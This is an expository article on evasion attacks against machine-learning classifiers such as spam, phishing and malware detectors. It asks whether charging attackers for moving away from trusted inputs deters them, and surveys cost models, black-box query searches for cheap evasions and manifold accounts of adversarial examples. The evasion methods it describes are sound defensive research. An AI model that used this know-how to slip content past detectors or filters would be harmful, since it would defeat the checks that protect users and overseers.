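# Does making attackers move away from trusted inputs protect a classifier?

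## What does it mean to charge an attacker for leaving trusted inputs?

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input. A spam filter labels an email "spam" or "legitimate", and a digit classifier labels a picture of a handwritten digit with a number from 0 to 9. Developers usually build classifiers with machine learning. They fit the program to examples with known labels, then measure its error rate on other labeled examples that they held back. That error rate is good evidence of how the classifier will perform on inputs that resemble the examples, but poor evidence of how it will perform on other inputs, which an attacker is free to send.

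An evasion attack changes an input while the classifier is in use, causing a wrong label. Tampering with the training data is a separate attack, called poisoning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces research on evasion to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues got spam past linear filters with a few changes that left the messages readable. Lowd and Meek did the same soon afterwards.

A linear filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights in a message, and labels the message spam if the total is above a threshold. Suppose "pills" weighs 3, "discount" weighs 2, "meeting" weighs −2 and the threshold is 0. A message with one "pills" and one "discount" scores 5. The spammer changes "pills" to "p1lls", which has no weight, and adds "meeting" twice. The score is now −2, so the message goes through. Three edits were enough because he chose the words with the largest weights.

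Penalizing edits like these requires a way to measure them. A classifier works on a list of numbers called features, such as word counts or pixel brightnesses. Displacement is how far the attacker moves that list, and a norm is a way to measure it. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes to all features, L2 is straight-line distance, and L-infinity is the largest single change. For example, a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels might have gray levels from 0 to 255. Raising all 784 pixels by 10 levels gives an L1 change of 7,840, an L2 change of 280 and an L-infinity change of 10. Turning one pixel from black to white gives 255 under all three norms. The single-pixel edit is therefore about 25 times as large as the other edit under L-infinity, but only about one-thirtieth as large under L1.

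The choice of norm therefore matters a good deal. Vorobeychik (2023), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, observes that security papers tend to use L1 or L2 and vision papers L2 or L-infinity, and attributes the difference more to convention than to analysis of the threat. All these norms also measure only the size of a change, ignoring its direction and where in the input space it happens, as Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*.

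How hard a classifier is to evade also depends on what the attacker knows. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes white-box attackers, who know the whole system, from black-box attackers, who know almost nothing about it and may only be able to send inputs and observe the results. Gray-box attackers fall in between. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, and until someone has tried one, we don't know how hard the defence is to evade. As an example, Biggio and Roli describe a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files that Šrndić and Laskov tested in 2013. Šrndić and Laskov's most aggressive evasion strategy worked on 0.025% of the files, and they credited the detector's nonlinearity, but the strategy was suited to linear classifiers. When Biggio and a team that included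 both of them instead followed the gradient, the direction in which the classifier's score changes fastest, they evaded nonlinear classifiers too. Šrndić and Laskov later used that method to evade detectors of the kind they had thought robust.

### Two distances

The trusted region is the part of input space that resembles the data developers used to train and check the classifier. Its boundary is fuzzy because someone has to decide how much resemblance is enough. A spam filter's trusted region has at least two parts: familiar spam and familiar legitimate mail.

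The distance an attacker has gone can then mean either how far the input moved from where it started or how far it now lies from the trusted region. People often confuse the two, but an input can move a long way and still be inside the trusted region.

Suppose each email is described by two numbers, its count of sales words and its count of office words. Familiar spam fills a disc of radius 2 around (8, 1), familiar legitimate mail fills a disc of radius 2 around (1, 8), and the two discs make up the trusted region. The filter labels an email spam when it has more sales words than office words. A spammer who starts at (8, 1) could add eight office words and reach (8, 9), which the filter passes. That email is 8 from the start and about 5.1 outside the trusted region. He could instead replace seven sales words with seven office words and reach (1, 8). That email is farther from the start,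 at about 9.9, but its distance from the trusted region is zero because it lies at the centre of the legitimate disc. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs would catch the first email and miss the second.

A message at (1, 8) can still sell something if its pitch is in a part of the message that the features don't measure. In 2005 spammers began putting their text inside an attached image, which left text filters with no incriminating words to count.

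Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, built an attack that contains both distances. The attacker looks for the input $x$ that solves

$$\min_x \; g(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}.$$

Here $g$ is the classifier's score, which is high for malicious inputs, and $x^0$ is the starting input. The budget $d_{\max}$ is a fixed cap on displacement from $x^0$. The $x_i$ are $n$ legitimate samples that the attacker has collected. The function $k$ is large when $x$ is close to one of them, and $h$ sets what counts as close. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the attack pulls $x$ towards these samples.

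In one experiment, the attacker altered a handwritten 3 so that a linear classifier would label it as a 7. The L1 budget limited the total change to 5,000 gray levels, about 2.5% of the maximum possible for an image of that size. With no penalty for leaving trusted inputs ($\lambda = 0$), the attack succeeded quickly, but the result only weakly resembled a 7. With $\lambda = 10$, the image became something like a blend of a 3 and a 7, and the classifier's score fell more slowly. As in the email example, moving toward the trusted region of the wrong class was a longer route. The attacker may still prefer it when he doesn't know the classifier exactly, because the classifier's behaviour in empty regions is hard to predict.

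Biggio and Roli distinguish errors in sparsely populated regions, which they call blind-spot evasion points, from attack inputs whose features have become indistinguishable from those of another class. No learning algorithm helps against the second kind, because the features no longer contain the difference. They describe a photograph of laundry detergent that a robot's vision system labelled as a cup, and report that with enough perturbation, a deep network's internal features for such images match those of the wrong class long before the images look like that class.

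### The argument, premise by premise

The hope of protecting a classifier by making departure expensive rests on five claims:

1. The classifier's errors lie outside the trusted region.
2. To reach them, the attacker must move his input a long way from its start.
3. The further he moves it, the more he pays.
4. The price exceeds his gain, that is, what a successful attack is worth to him.
5. He has no cheaper route made of mild perturbations, changes small enough that each is cheap or unremarkable taken alone, spread over features, inputs or time.

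The first premise has long been used to explain why attacks on image classifiers work. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023) describes an early suggestion that adversarial images lie where natural data have low probability. It also describes a variant in which the attack pushes an image off the data manifold, the thin, curved set on which natural data are thought to lie. A plausible mechanism is that training penalises mistakes on the training examples, so the classifier can assign almost any label in regions with hardly any examples and incur almost no penalty.

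The first premise concerns distance from the trusted region and the second concerns distance from the attacker's starting point, so the second does not automatically follow from the first. By the triangle inequality, if every error lies at least $r$ outside the trusted region and the attacker starts inside it, he has to move at least $r$. If he starts a distance $s$ outside, the guarantee shrinks to $r - s$. The guarantee therefore depends on where the attacker starts, which is often his choice. Moving far also doesn't imply ending far from the trusted region, since the spammer who travelled 9.9 finished at distance zero from it.

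The third and fourth premises require a cost that the attacker weighs against his gain, but much of the research instead sets a budget, which divides changes into permitted and forbidden. The relevant quantity is the minimal evasion cost, the lowest cost at which the attacker can obtain the label he wants. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) reports that early work on evasion used costs, and that the field largely replaced them with norms after the discovery of adversarial images. The paper argues for returning to costs, measured in units that matter to the attacker. Premise 4 seems hard to check otherwise, because a gain in dollars can't be compared with a displacement in gray levels.

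### Who imposes the cost

Part of the penalty for changing an attack comes from outside the classifier, because some edits damage the attack itself. A spam message has to sell something, a malicious program has to run, and a phishing page (a fake login page that collects passwords) has to fool a person after it has fooled the detector. Biggio and colleagues note that removing an object from a malicious PDF risks corrupting the file, while adding objects is easy.

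Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, measured this kind of penalty with 470 participants. Half of them judged a mix of legitimate pages and ordinary phishing pages. The other half judged legitimate pages mixed with phishing pages that had evaded a detector, some made in the laboratory and some collected from real attackers. Each laboratory page had one of four changes: extra images in the footer, typos in the text, a password field that showed the password, or a new background. All the changes except typos deceived people about as well as unaltered phishing pages did. Users noticed typos significantly more, but tended to overlook a new background, which is a much bigger visual change. So there was a penalty for some changes, but it did not depend on how big the change looked, which is a difficulty for premise 3. (The participants knew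 that the study was about phishing, so they were probably more alert than people normally are.) The pages from real attackers were easier to spot than unaltered phishing pages, so getting past the detector had apparently made them less convincing.

The defender can also make attacks harder by giving the classifier a rejection option, which lets it refuse to label unfamiliar inputs, or by demanding extra verification. Whether that deters attackers depends on how much they stand to gain. Vassilev and colleagues describe ID.me, a face-recognition service that US state agencies used to check claims for unemployment benefits. In the second half of 2020, it found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes, and pictures or videos of other people. In a later case, according to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man used wigs to get fake driver's licences verified as part of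 a $2.5 million fraud, a sum that dwarfs the price of the wigs.

An attacker who doesn't know where the classifier's errors are also has to search for one, which takes computing time or queries to the classifier. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports that trying more candidate changes at each step of an attack increased both the computation required and the success rate, with diminishing returns beyond a certain point. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The effort of searching gives premise 3 little support, because an error close to the starting input can be harder to find than a distant one, and a spammer who has found a trick that works can reuse it on the next million messages.

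### Attackers who pick their own starting point

So far the attacker has started from a given input and been penalised for moving it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object that real attackers are seldom in that position. They found much the same rules in well over fifty papers on defences. The attacker receives a random input from the data, may change it by at most a small amount in some norm, and wins if the classifier mislabels the result. The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of inputs still labelled correctly after the worst allowed change. They then sorted plausible attackers by what those attackers are free to do.

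| What the attacker may submit | Starting input | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A change no human can detect | Given | None found |
| Any change that preserves the content | Given | A pirated boxing match, cropped or re-filmed to evade a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks real to a human | Attacker's choice | A disguise worn past a face-recognition camera and guards |
| Anything that carries the payload | Attacker's choice | Spam, malware |
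| Anything at all | Attacker's choice | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The first row matches the standard rules most closely, but Gilmer and colleagues could find no compelling real case of it. Image spam belongs in the fourth row because spammers composed the images from scratch, so there was no original from which to measure displacement. Even where an original exists, an attacker may have no reason to stay close to it. Much research imagines an attacker who puts subtle marks on a stop sign to confuse a self-driving car, when he could knock the sign over instead. Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to change anything. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, he submits ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Any classifier that makes errors on ordinary data is vulnerable to this attack, and those errors lie inside the trusted region, at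 zero displacement.

They also tested a digit classifier that had withstood many attempts to break it within its L-infinity budget. Changing only the background pixels, by any amount, reduced its accuracy to zero, although the digits stayed legible. When they drew a line across the image at random angles, it took a median of 6 queries to find an error.

This weakens the second of the five premises more than the others. If many different messages would serve a spammer equally well, his minimal evasion cost is the lowest cost over all of them, so another acceptable message can lower it but never raise it. A defender who measures the cost from one randomly drawn message will overestimate it, perhaps badly.

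Evidence from practice mostly supports the objection. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, conclude from industry case studies that attackers succeed with simple tactics, and they ask researchers to model threats in terms of cost. In one case, which Vassilev and colleagues also describe, analysts reviewed 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial pages, made by cropping, masking or blurring images, with no sign of optimisation. The sample is biased, though, because it would have missed any well-optimised page that the detector confidently passed as legitimate. Attackers may also favour simple tactics only because those tactics still work.

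On a related point, Ian Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors on the paper, who hold that a classifier with errors in a larger volume of input space should be easier to attack. He argues that volume is mostly irrelevant to security, which depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable, and shared between models. Some well-known attacks reliably succeed by exploiting errors that occupy no volume. On this view, a defence could leave most errors in place and still make attacks harder, if the remaining errors are hard to find.

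Gilmer and colleagues also do not reject cost as a defence. They write that a malware classifier that makes mistakes may still be useful if it relies on features that are expensive for the attacker to alter and the economics are right. This version of the proposal requires only knowing how much each feature costs to fake, without a starting input or a norm.

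## How do cost-based models price the attacker's movement?

To rely on features that are hard for an attacker to change, a defender has to predict which changes the attacker will make and when he will give up. Researchers have built several cost-based models for this, which differ in what they assign a cost to, who knows the costs and who moves first.

### A price for each feature

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models a game between a spam filter and a spammer. Changing feature $i$ from $x_i$ to $x_i'$ costs the spammer $W_i(x_i, x_i')$, and the total cost of disguising a message, $W(x,x')$, is the sum of these costs over all the features he changes. His gain, $\Delta U_A$, is the value to him of a delivered message minus the value of a blocked one.

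The filter uses naive Bayes, a method that learns how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, then adds up the evidence from the words in a new message. Suppose a message $x$ is above the spam threshold by $\text{gap}(x)$ points, and changing feature $i$ to $x_i'$ removes $\Delta_i(x_i')$ points. The spammer's problem is

$$\min_{\delta}\; \sum_{i}\sum_{x_i'} W_i(x_i,x_i')\,\delta_{i,x_i'} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i}\sum_{x_i'} \Delta_i(x_i')\,\delta_{i,x_i'} \ge \text{gap}(x), \quad \sum_{x_i'} \delta_{i,x_i'} \le 1 \text{ for each } i.$$

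Here $\delta_{i,x_i'}$ is 1 if he makes that change and 0 if he doesn't. The last condition stops him from giving one feature two values at once. Dalvi and colleagues call the solution the minimum cost camouflage of $x$. If we write it as $x^*$, its price $W(x,x^*)$ is the minimal evasion cost, and the spammer uses the disguise only if

$$W(x,x^*) < \Delta U_A.$$

Otherwise he sends the message unchanged and the filter blocks it. Most later models keep some version of this deterrence rule.

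For example, suppose a message must lose 3 points and the spammer has three possible edits, each of which he can make once. Edit A removes 2 points at a cost of 3. Edits B and C each remove 1.5 points at a cost of 2. His gain is 5. The last column of the table shows what happens if the defender raises the cost of B from 2 to 4.

| Edits | Points removed | Cost | Cost after B's price rises |
|---|---|---|---|
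| A | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| B and C | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| A and C | 3.5 | 5 | 5 |
| A and B | 3.5 | 5 | 7 |
| A, B and C | 5 | 7 | 9 |

At the original prices, the spammer picks B and C, pays 4 and makes a profit of 1. After the rise, he switches to A and C, which cost 5, and he no longer profits. The defender raised B's price by 2, but the cost of the attack rose by only 1 because the spammer replaced B with A. Raising B's price further would not change the cost of A and C, so a spammer with a gain of 5.5 would keep attacking however expensive B became. To stop him, the defender would have to raise the price of A or C too. Raising C to 4 as well, for example, would bring the cheapest attack to 7. Raising an edit's price increases the cost of the attack by the full amount only when every successful combination includes that edit.

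Finding the lowest-cost combination is a form of the knapsack problem, which has no known method that is fast on every large case. Dalvi and colleagues make it manageable by rounding the scores to whole numbers and building up the answer one feature at a time. They also give a shortcut for identifying spammers who will be deterred. In the example, no edit removes more than 0.75 points per unit of cost, so removing 3 points must cost at least 4, and a spammer with a gain below 4 won't attack. But the shortcut can understate the cost. After B's cost rises, C still removes 0.75 points per unit, so the bound stays at 4 when the true minimum is 5.

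Real attackers often have many more substitutes than a list of features suggests. In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, Li and Vorobeychik note that a spammer can replace "money" with "cash" or misspell "clearance" and keep the message nearly intact. A distance-based cost counts the lost word, and possibly the new one, even though the spammer has lost hardly anything. Li and Vorobeychik instead grouped interchangeable words and counted only the lowest-cost substitution within each group. On a collection of Enron emails, this made the cost of evasion much lower than the distance-based cost implied, and the difference grew with the size of the groups. One remedy is to give the classifier a single feature for the whole group, so that swapping "money" for "cash" doesn't change the score.

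### What the spam experiment found

Dalvi and colleagues tried their model on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. They set the spammer's gain from a delivered spam message at 20. In one scenario, the spammer could add words at a cost of 1 each. In another, each added character cost 0.1. In a third, the spammer could replace words with synonyms at a cost of 1 per replacement.

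They then built a filter that anticipates the disguise. When a message $x'$ arrives, the filter works out which spam messages the spammer would have turned into exactly $x'$, and adds up their probabilities:

$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} P(x \mid \text{spam}),$$

where $A(x)$ is the message he sends in place of $x$. If the total is high enough compared with the probability of $x'$ as legitimate mail, the filter blocks it. The table gives the results when blocking a legitimate message counts as ten times worse than letting a spam message through.

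| What the spammer does | Spam missed by ordinary filter (of 481) | Spam missed by anticipating filter (of 481) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not reported |
| Adds words | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words, paying by the character | 477 | 94 |
| Swaps in synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Once the spammer could add words, the ordinary filter missed every spam message, while the filter designed to anticipate the attack did about as well as if the spammer had changed nothing. It blocked no legitimate messages in the two word-adding scenarios and only one in the synonym scenario.

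These results don't show that higher costs deter attacks, because the costs stayed the same throughout. The new filter worked because a spammer who always chooses the lowest-cost disguise is predictable. The spammer was still optimising against the old filter, so this was not an adaptive attack. Both sides also knew each other's costs and gains, which Dalvi and colleagues admit is unlikely in practice.

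They did let the contest run for more rounds in the word-adding scenario. In each round, the spammer fitted a naive Bayes model to the current filter's decisions and attacked that model. The anticipating filter beat the ordinary one every time, but neither side settled on a fixed strategy. The spammer added innocent-looking words until the filter learned to associate them with spam, then dropped them. The filter then saw those words mostly in legitimate mail, which made them useful to the spammer again.

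### Finding a cheap evasion without knowing the filter

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, drop the assumption that the attacker knows the classifier and give him only black-box access. He starts with an ideal input $x^a$, such as the email with the best sales pitch, and pays for every departure from it:

$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x_i - x_i^a|.$$

The weight $a_i$ is the cost of changing feature $i$ by one unit. For instance, removing the product's name should cost more than removing most other words. Lowd and Meek define the minimal adversarial cost as the lowest value of $a(x)$ among inputs that the classifier passes. This is the minimal evasion cost again, and it measures distance from the attacker's starting input. The trusted region doesn't appear in the formula.

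If the classifier is linear and the features can take any value, the attacker needs to change only one of them. Let $w_i$ be the classifier's weight on feature $i$, and let $g$ be the number of points he must remove. Each unit of money spent on feature $i$ removes at most $|w_i|/a_i$ points, so no combination can beat the feature with the best ratio:

$$\text{minimal evasion cost} = \frac{g}{\max_i |w_i|/a_i}.$$

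The attacker spends his whole budget on that feature. If the penalty per unit rose with the size of the change, he would have a reason to spread his changes across several features.

The three-edit example turns out differently under these assumptions. If the spammer could make edit C twice, he would remove 3 points at a cost of 4 using C alone, and raising B's cost would have no effect. Raising it helped the defender in the original example only because each edit had a limit. When changes are unlimited, a defender must raise the cost of changing every feature that shares the best ratio, or the attacker will use one whose cost stayed the same.

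To find the best feature, the attacker takes one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes. He changes the first into the second, one feature at a time, until the label flips. The last feature he changed is therefore one that matters. He then brings the message close to the boundary and tests how far he has to move each of the other features to flip the label. From these distances he can work out the features' relative weights. Lowd and Meek prove that the number of queries this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

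The attacker's task is harder when the filter only registers whether each word is present or absent, because he gains nothing by repeating a word. Working out which words matter to the filter can then be intractable, but he can find a low-cost message without doing so. He starts with a message that passes, undoes any unnecessary changes, and then looks for single changes that can each replace two of the remaining ones. If all changes cost the same, his cost is at most twice the minimum once no such swaps remain. This is because, if another set of changes could get the message through with fewer than half as many, at least one of them would help more than two of his combined, and he could still make a swap.

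Lowd and Meek ran this attack on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. One used naive Bayes to fit its weights, and the other used maximum entropy. The attacker could choose words from a 23,000-word dictionary or a shorter list.

| Filter | Words available | Median words changed | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 most common | 34 | 25,000 |
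| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 most common | 12 | 10,000 |

Over half the time, the disguise's cost was at most 17% above the minimum, and in the worst case it was 50% above it. These figures exclude the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs in which the attacker never found a first word that flipped the label. Lowd and Meek think a real attacker could usually get around this by trying another pair of messages.

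The maximum entropy filter took fewer word changes to evade because it had more large weights, so each well-chosen word shifted its score further. If a delivered message were worth 20 word changes to the attacker, as in the experiment by Dalvi and colleagues, the typical disguise would take too many changes to be worthwhile against naive Bayes but well under 20 against maximum entropy. Under the deterrence rule, one filter can therefore deter an attacker when another trained on the same mail does not, even though the cost of each change is the same for both.

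The cost function also leaves out queries. If one query cost a thousandth as much as changing a word, the typical dictionary search against naive Bayes would cost 261 units, compared with 23 for the disguise it found. A spammer may be able to spread the search cost over many messages. He could also use the shorter word list, which cut the search by about 90% but raised the median disguise from 23 words to 34. Lowd and Meek didn't design their method to save queries, so a defender shouldn't find these counts very reassuring.

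### From straight boundaries to curved ones

A linear classifier divides the input space with a flat boundary. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extends the analysis to any classifier whose blocked inputs or passed inputs form a convex region. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a disc or a cube.

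Suppose the blocked region is convex and the attacker's cost is a weighted L1 distance from his starting point. The inputs he can reach at a cost of at most $C$ form a diamond around that point. With $D$ features, the diamond has $2D$ corners, each reached by changing one feature in one direction until the cost is $C$. Every other input in the diamond is a weighted average of the corners, so if the classifier blocks all the corners, convexity implies that it blocks the whole diamond. Here too, then, if the attacker can evade the classifier at a cost of at most $C$, he can do it by changing only one feature, even if the boundary is curved.

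The attacker can test the corners, adjust $C$ and repeat. With 1,000 features and initial bounds on the cost that differ by a factor of 1,000, he gets within 10% of the minimum cost in 7 rounds of at most 2,000 queries each. A refined version of the search needs fewer queries. He does not need to map the boundary, which can take exponentially many queries for a general convex region.

The result changes when the passed region is the convex one. This is the natural shape for an anomaly detector, which passes inputs that resemble normal data and blocks the rest. Suppose a detector uses the earlier counts of sales words and office words, and passes only emails in the disc of radius 2 around (1, 8). A spammer at (8, 1) can't reach the disc by changing one count, because his email has too many sales words and too few office words. The lowest-cost change that reaches it alters both counts, at an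 L1 cost of about 11.2. Under the earlier linear filter, removing seven sales words would have been enough.

Corner tests no longer work in this case. Nelson and colleagues use a randomised search instead, and their bound on the number of queries grows roughly as $D^5$. For $D = 1{,}000$ features that is on the order of $10^{15}$ queries, so the method is efficient only in theory. This does not show that such a detector is safe, since the attacker may accept a disguise whose cost is well above the minimum, and the model assumes he already has one input that passes.

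The group's longer paper, *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), covers features that have infinite or zero cost to change. If a feature has infinite cost, such as a link that the spam must contain, the attacker leaves it out of the search. Zero-cost features are harder to analyze, because an evasion that costs nothing may lie arbitrarily far from the original input.

### Charging for the destination

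In the models so far, the attacker pays for each feature he changes. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, study costs that depend on what the attacker has at the start and what he needs at the end. Their game has two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier $f$ that outputs 1 for "accept" and −1 for "reject". Contestant sees it and changes his input from $x$ to whichever $y$ maximises

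$$f(y) - c(x,y),$$

where $c(x,y)$ is the cost of the change. Acceptance instead of rejection is worth $1 - (-1) = 2$, so he moves only if the cost is below 2. Jury wants to label people according to their original inputs, before any manipulation.

Contestant needn't be a criminal. Hardt and colleagues start from the finding that children do better at school when their parents own many books. A school that used this fact in admissions would encourage parents to fill the attic with books that nobody reads. The cost of going from 50 books to 100 is the price of the extra books. More generally, a separable cost has the form

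$$c(x,y) = \max\{0,\; c_2(y) - c_1(x)\},$$

where $c_2(y)$ measures what the new position requires and $c_1(x)$ what the old one already supplies. When the two functions are the same, Contestant pays the difference in value between the positions, and moving to one of equal or lower value is free.

With separable costs, an optimal strategy for Jury is to accept everyone for whom $c_2$ is above some threshold $s$. A contestant can profitably reach that threshold if $c_1(x) > s - 2$. If Jury wants to accept everyone who started with $c_1(x) > t$, she sets the published threshold at $t + 2$.

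Suppose admission is worth the price of 50 books, and the school wants children from homes that had at least 100 books before the rule was announced. It publishes a threshold of 150. A family with 110 books buys 40 more. A family with 90 would have to buy 60, which costs more than admission is worth, so it doesn't buy them. The school admits the families it wanted, except perhaps those with exactly 100 books, who are indifferent between buying 50 more and not applying. But families with between 100 and 150 books must buy books they don't need. The families that move are the ones the school wants to accept, and the rule deters the others.

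This result is stronger than the spam experiment in one respect, because Contestant responds to the classifier that Jury actually uses. But Jury loses information in exchange for that robustness. If two positions have the same value under the cost function, Contestant can switch between them without penalty, so Jury gains nothing by treating them differently. She can choose only the threshold. A feature may predict the true label very well and still be useless to her because Contestant can fake it without penalty.

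Separable costs can also let the attacker offset an increase in one feature by lowering another. Suppose two features each cost 1 per unit to raise. If he raises one by 5 and lowers the other by 5, the total value hasn't changed, so the cost is zero. If each increase were counted separately, the cost would be 5. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) shows that the two kinds of cost agree when he only raises features. It also shows that if he has a best response when increases are counted separately and the classifier is linear with nonnegative weights, he has one that only raises features. The offset makes sense for money tied up in books that a family can sell, but less sense for a spammer who makes one part of his message worse and another part better.

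Hardt and colleagues tested their classifier on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Their model assigned a high cost to removing links or phone numbers, which a spammer needs, and a low cost to adding words. When spammers gamed the classifiers even a little, the new classifier was more accurate than a standard linear one, including when the assumed costs were somewhat wrong. However, the costs were the researchers' rough guesses, and the spammers' responses were simulated.

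For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even to approximate Jury's best accuracy closely, so probably no efficient method exists. This holds even when the cost obeys the usual rules for a distance. Any cost on a finite set of inputs is the minimum of several separable costs, as if the attacker could choose among several routes, each with its own separable cost. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm can handle this, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of routes. The attacker's ability to switch routes therefore makes the defender's calculation harder as well as weakening deterrence.

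Recent work keeps the basic rule and varies the details. In *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025), moving costs $c$ per unit of L2 distance, and people move to the nearest accepted point if getting there costs less than 1, so they move less than $1/c$. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) puts an adjustable weight on the cost and questions whether people respond as rationally as the standard model assumes. In *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026), the costs are uncertain and depend on the defender's own decisions. In its experiments, a classifier that took this effect into account made manipulation more costly and was more accurate than one that ignored it.

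### Charging for getting caught

A different approach is to charge the attacker for detection and let him move freely. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, give the attacker the payoff

$$R(v) - c_d \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{the defender detects } v],$$

where $R(v)$ is the reward from attack $v$ and $c_d$ is the cost of being caught. The bracketed term is 1 if the defender detects the attack and 0 otherwise. Making an attack milder costs nothing directly, but it usually brings in less. The defender, meanwhile, weighs catching attackers against false alarms.

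In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing strategy alone, the defender picks a threshold on the attacker's reward at random, because the attacker would stay just below a fixed one. Suppose each additional hit on a target is worth 1 and the penalty for detection is 120. Over the range where the defender randomises, each extra hit raises the chance of detection by 1/120, so the expected penalty rises by 1 and cancels the extra reward. The attacker therefore has no reason to prefer a mild attack to a severe one within this range.

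In this model, the attacker's choices follow the behaviour of ordinary users. If 3% of ordinary users make 20 hits and 1% make 25, he makes 20 hits three times as often as 25, so the defender gains nothing by concentrating on either number. He matches users' frequencies only for the more rewarding actions, since the others aren't worth his time. A penalty for detection can therefore drive an attacker to imitate the trusted data, which is a problem for any defence that expects him to move far from it.

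In the model, the attacker keeps his reward even when caught. Dritsoula and colleagues say this assumption doesn't fit a spam filter that blocks a message before anyone reads it. It fits a malicious phone app better, because the app may earn money for weeks before the store removes it.

### A price and a budget

When every attacker has the same gain and wants a single outcome, the deterrence rule works much like a budget. Dalvi and colleagues translate a gain of 20 and a price of 1 per word into an allowance of 20 words. If cost is proportional to L2 distance, the rule confines the attacker to a ball around his starting input, just as an L2 budget would. Li and Vorobeychik combine the two ideas. Their attacker seeks the lowest-cost evasion he can find with a limited number of queries, and gives up if its cost is over a fixed limit.

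The two approaches give different results when attackers' gains vary. Suppose spammers' gains are spread evenly between 0 and 10. Raising the minimal evasion cost from 4 to 5 reduces the share who attack from 60% to 50%. A defender who tests robustness with a budget of 5 sees no improvement, because an evasion exists within the budget both before and after the change. With a budget of 4.5, the defender would conclude that the change stops all evasion. Neither test shows that a tenth of the spammers have dropped out, or that those who remain earn less from each message.

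Budgets can also differ in how they combine the costs of changing several features. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) trains classifiers against a box, which gives each feature its own limit, and then tests them against an attacker who minimises a weighted sum of changes. The weights follow from the box's limits, so if one feature may move twice as far as another, each unit of change in it has half the weight.

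Even with matching weights, the box and the sum treat combinations of changes very differently. Suppose that moving any one feature to its limit costs 1. The box allows an attacker to move 50 features to their limits at once, which costs 50 under the sum, but doesn't allow him to move one feature twice as far, which costs only 2. Under the sum, an attacker with a gain of 10 would choose the second attack over the first.

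## Do successful attacks have to leave the trusted region, and how far?

None of these cost models establishes the first two premises, that the classifier's errors lie outside the trusted region and that an attacker must move far to reach one. Researchers have tested both premises mainly on images, using adversarial examples, which are images changed so slightly that a person would give them the same label as before but the classifier does not. They usually use the data manifold as a stand-in for the trusted region. Ordinary attacks leave the manifold but usually stop very close to it.

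### Why ordinary attacks leave the data manifold

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, but most such lists look like static. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, note that a neural network can compress natural images into 10 to 100 times fewer numbers and rebuild them with little visible loss. So from any photograph, relatively few directions lead along the manifold of natural-looking images, and the rest lead off it.

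Training hardly penalises mistakes off the manifold, so the classifier's decision boundary, the surface where the label changes, can go almost anywhere there. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) gives an example with a linear classifier. The images have a standard deviation of 1 along the direction that separates the classes, but only 0.001 along a second direction. Tilting the boundary along the second direction, from 9 degrees to 81 degrees, changes the labels of 0.2% of the images.

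The tilt also brings the boundary much closer to the data. An image 1 unit from the middle, measured in the first direction, was about 0.99 from the boundary before the tilt and is about 0.16 from it afterwards. To cross that 0.16, the attacker moves the image almost entirely in the second direction, by more than 150 standard deviations. The distance is short, but it takes the image far outside the trusted region relative to the data's natural variation.

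Tanay and Griffin found that linear classifiers tilt like this when they have too little regularisation, a penalty that discourages a classifier from fitting chance patterns in its training data. With a suitable amount of regularisation, the strongest adversarial examples disappeared.

Shamir and colleagues propose a related account of deep networks, in which training first pulls the boundary close to the whole manifold and then pushes it into shallow dimples so that each training example is on the correct side. Shallow dimples are enough if the classifier's score changes steeply at right angles to the manifold, and this steepness lets a short step off the manifold change the label.

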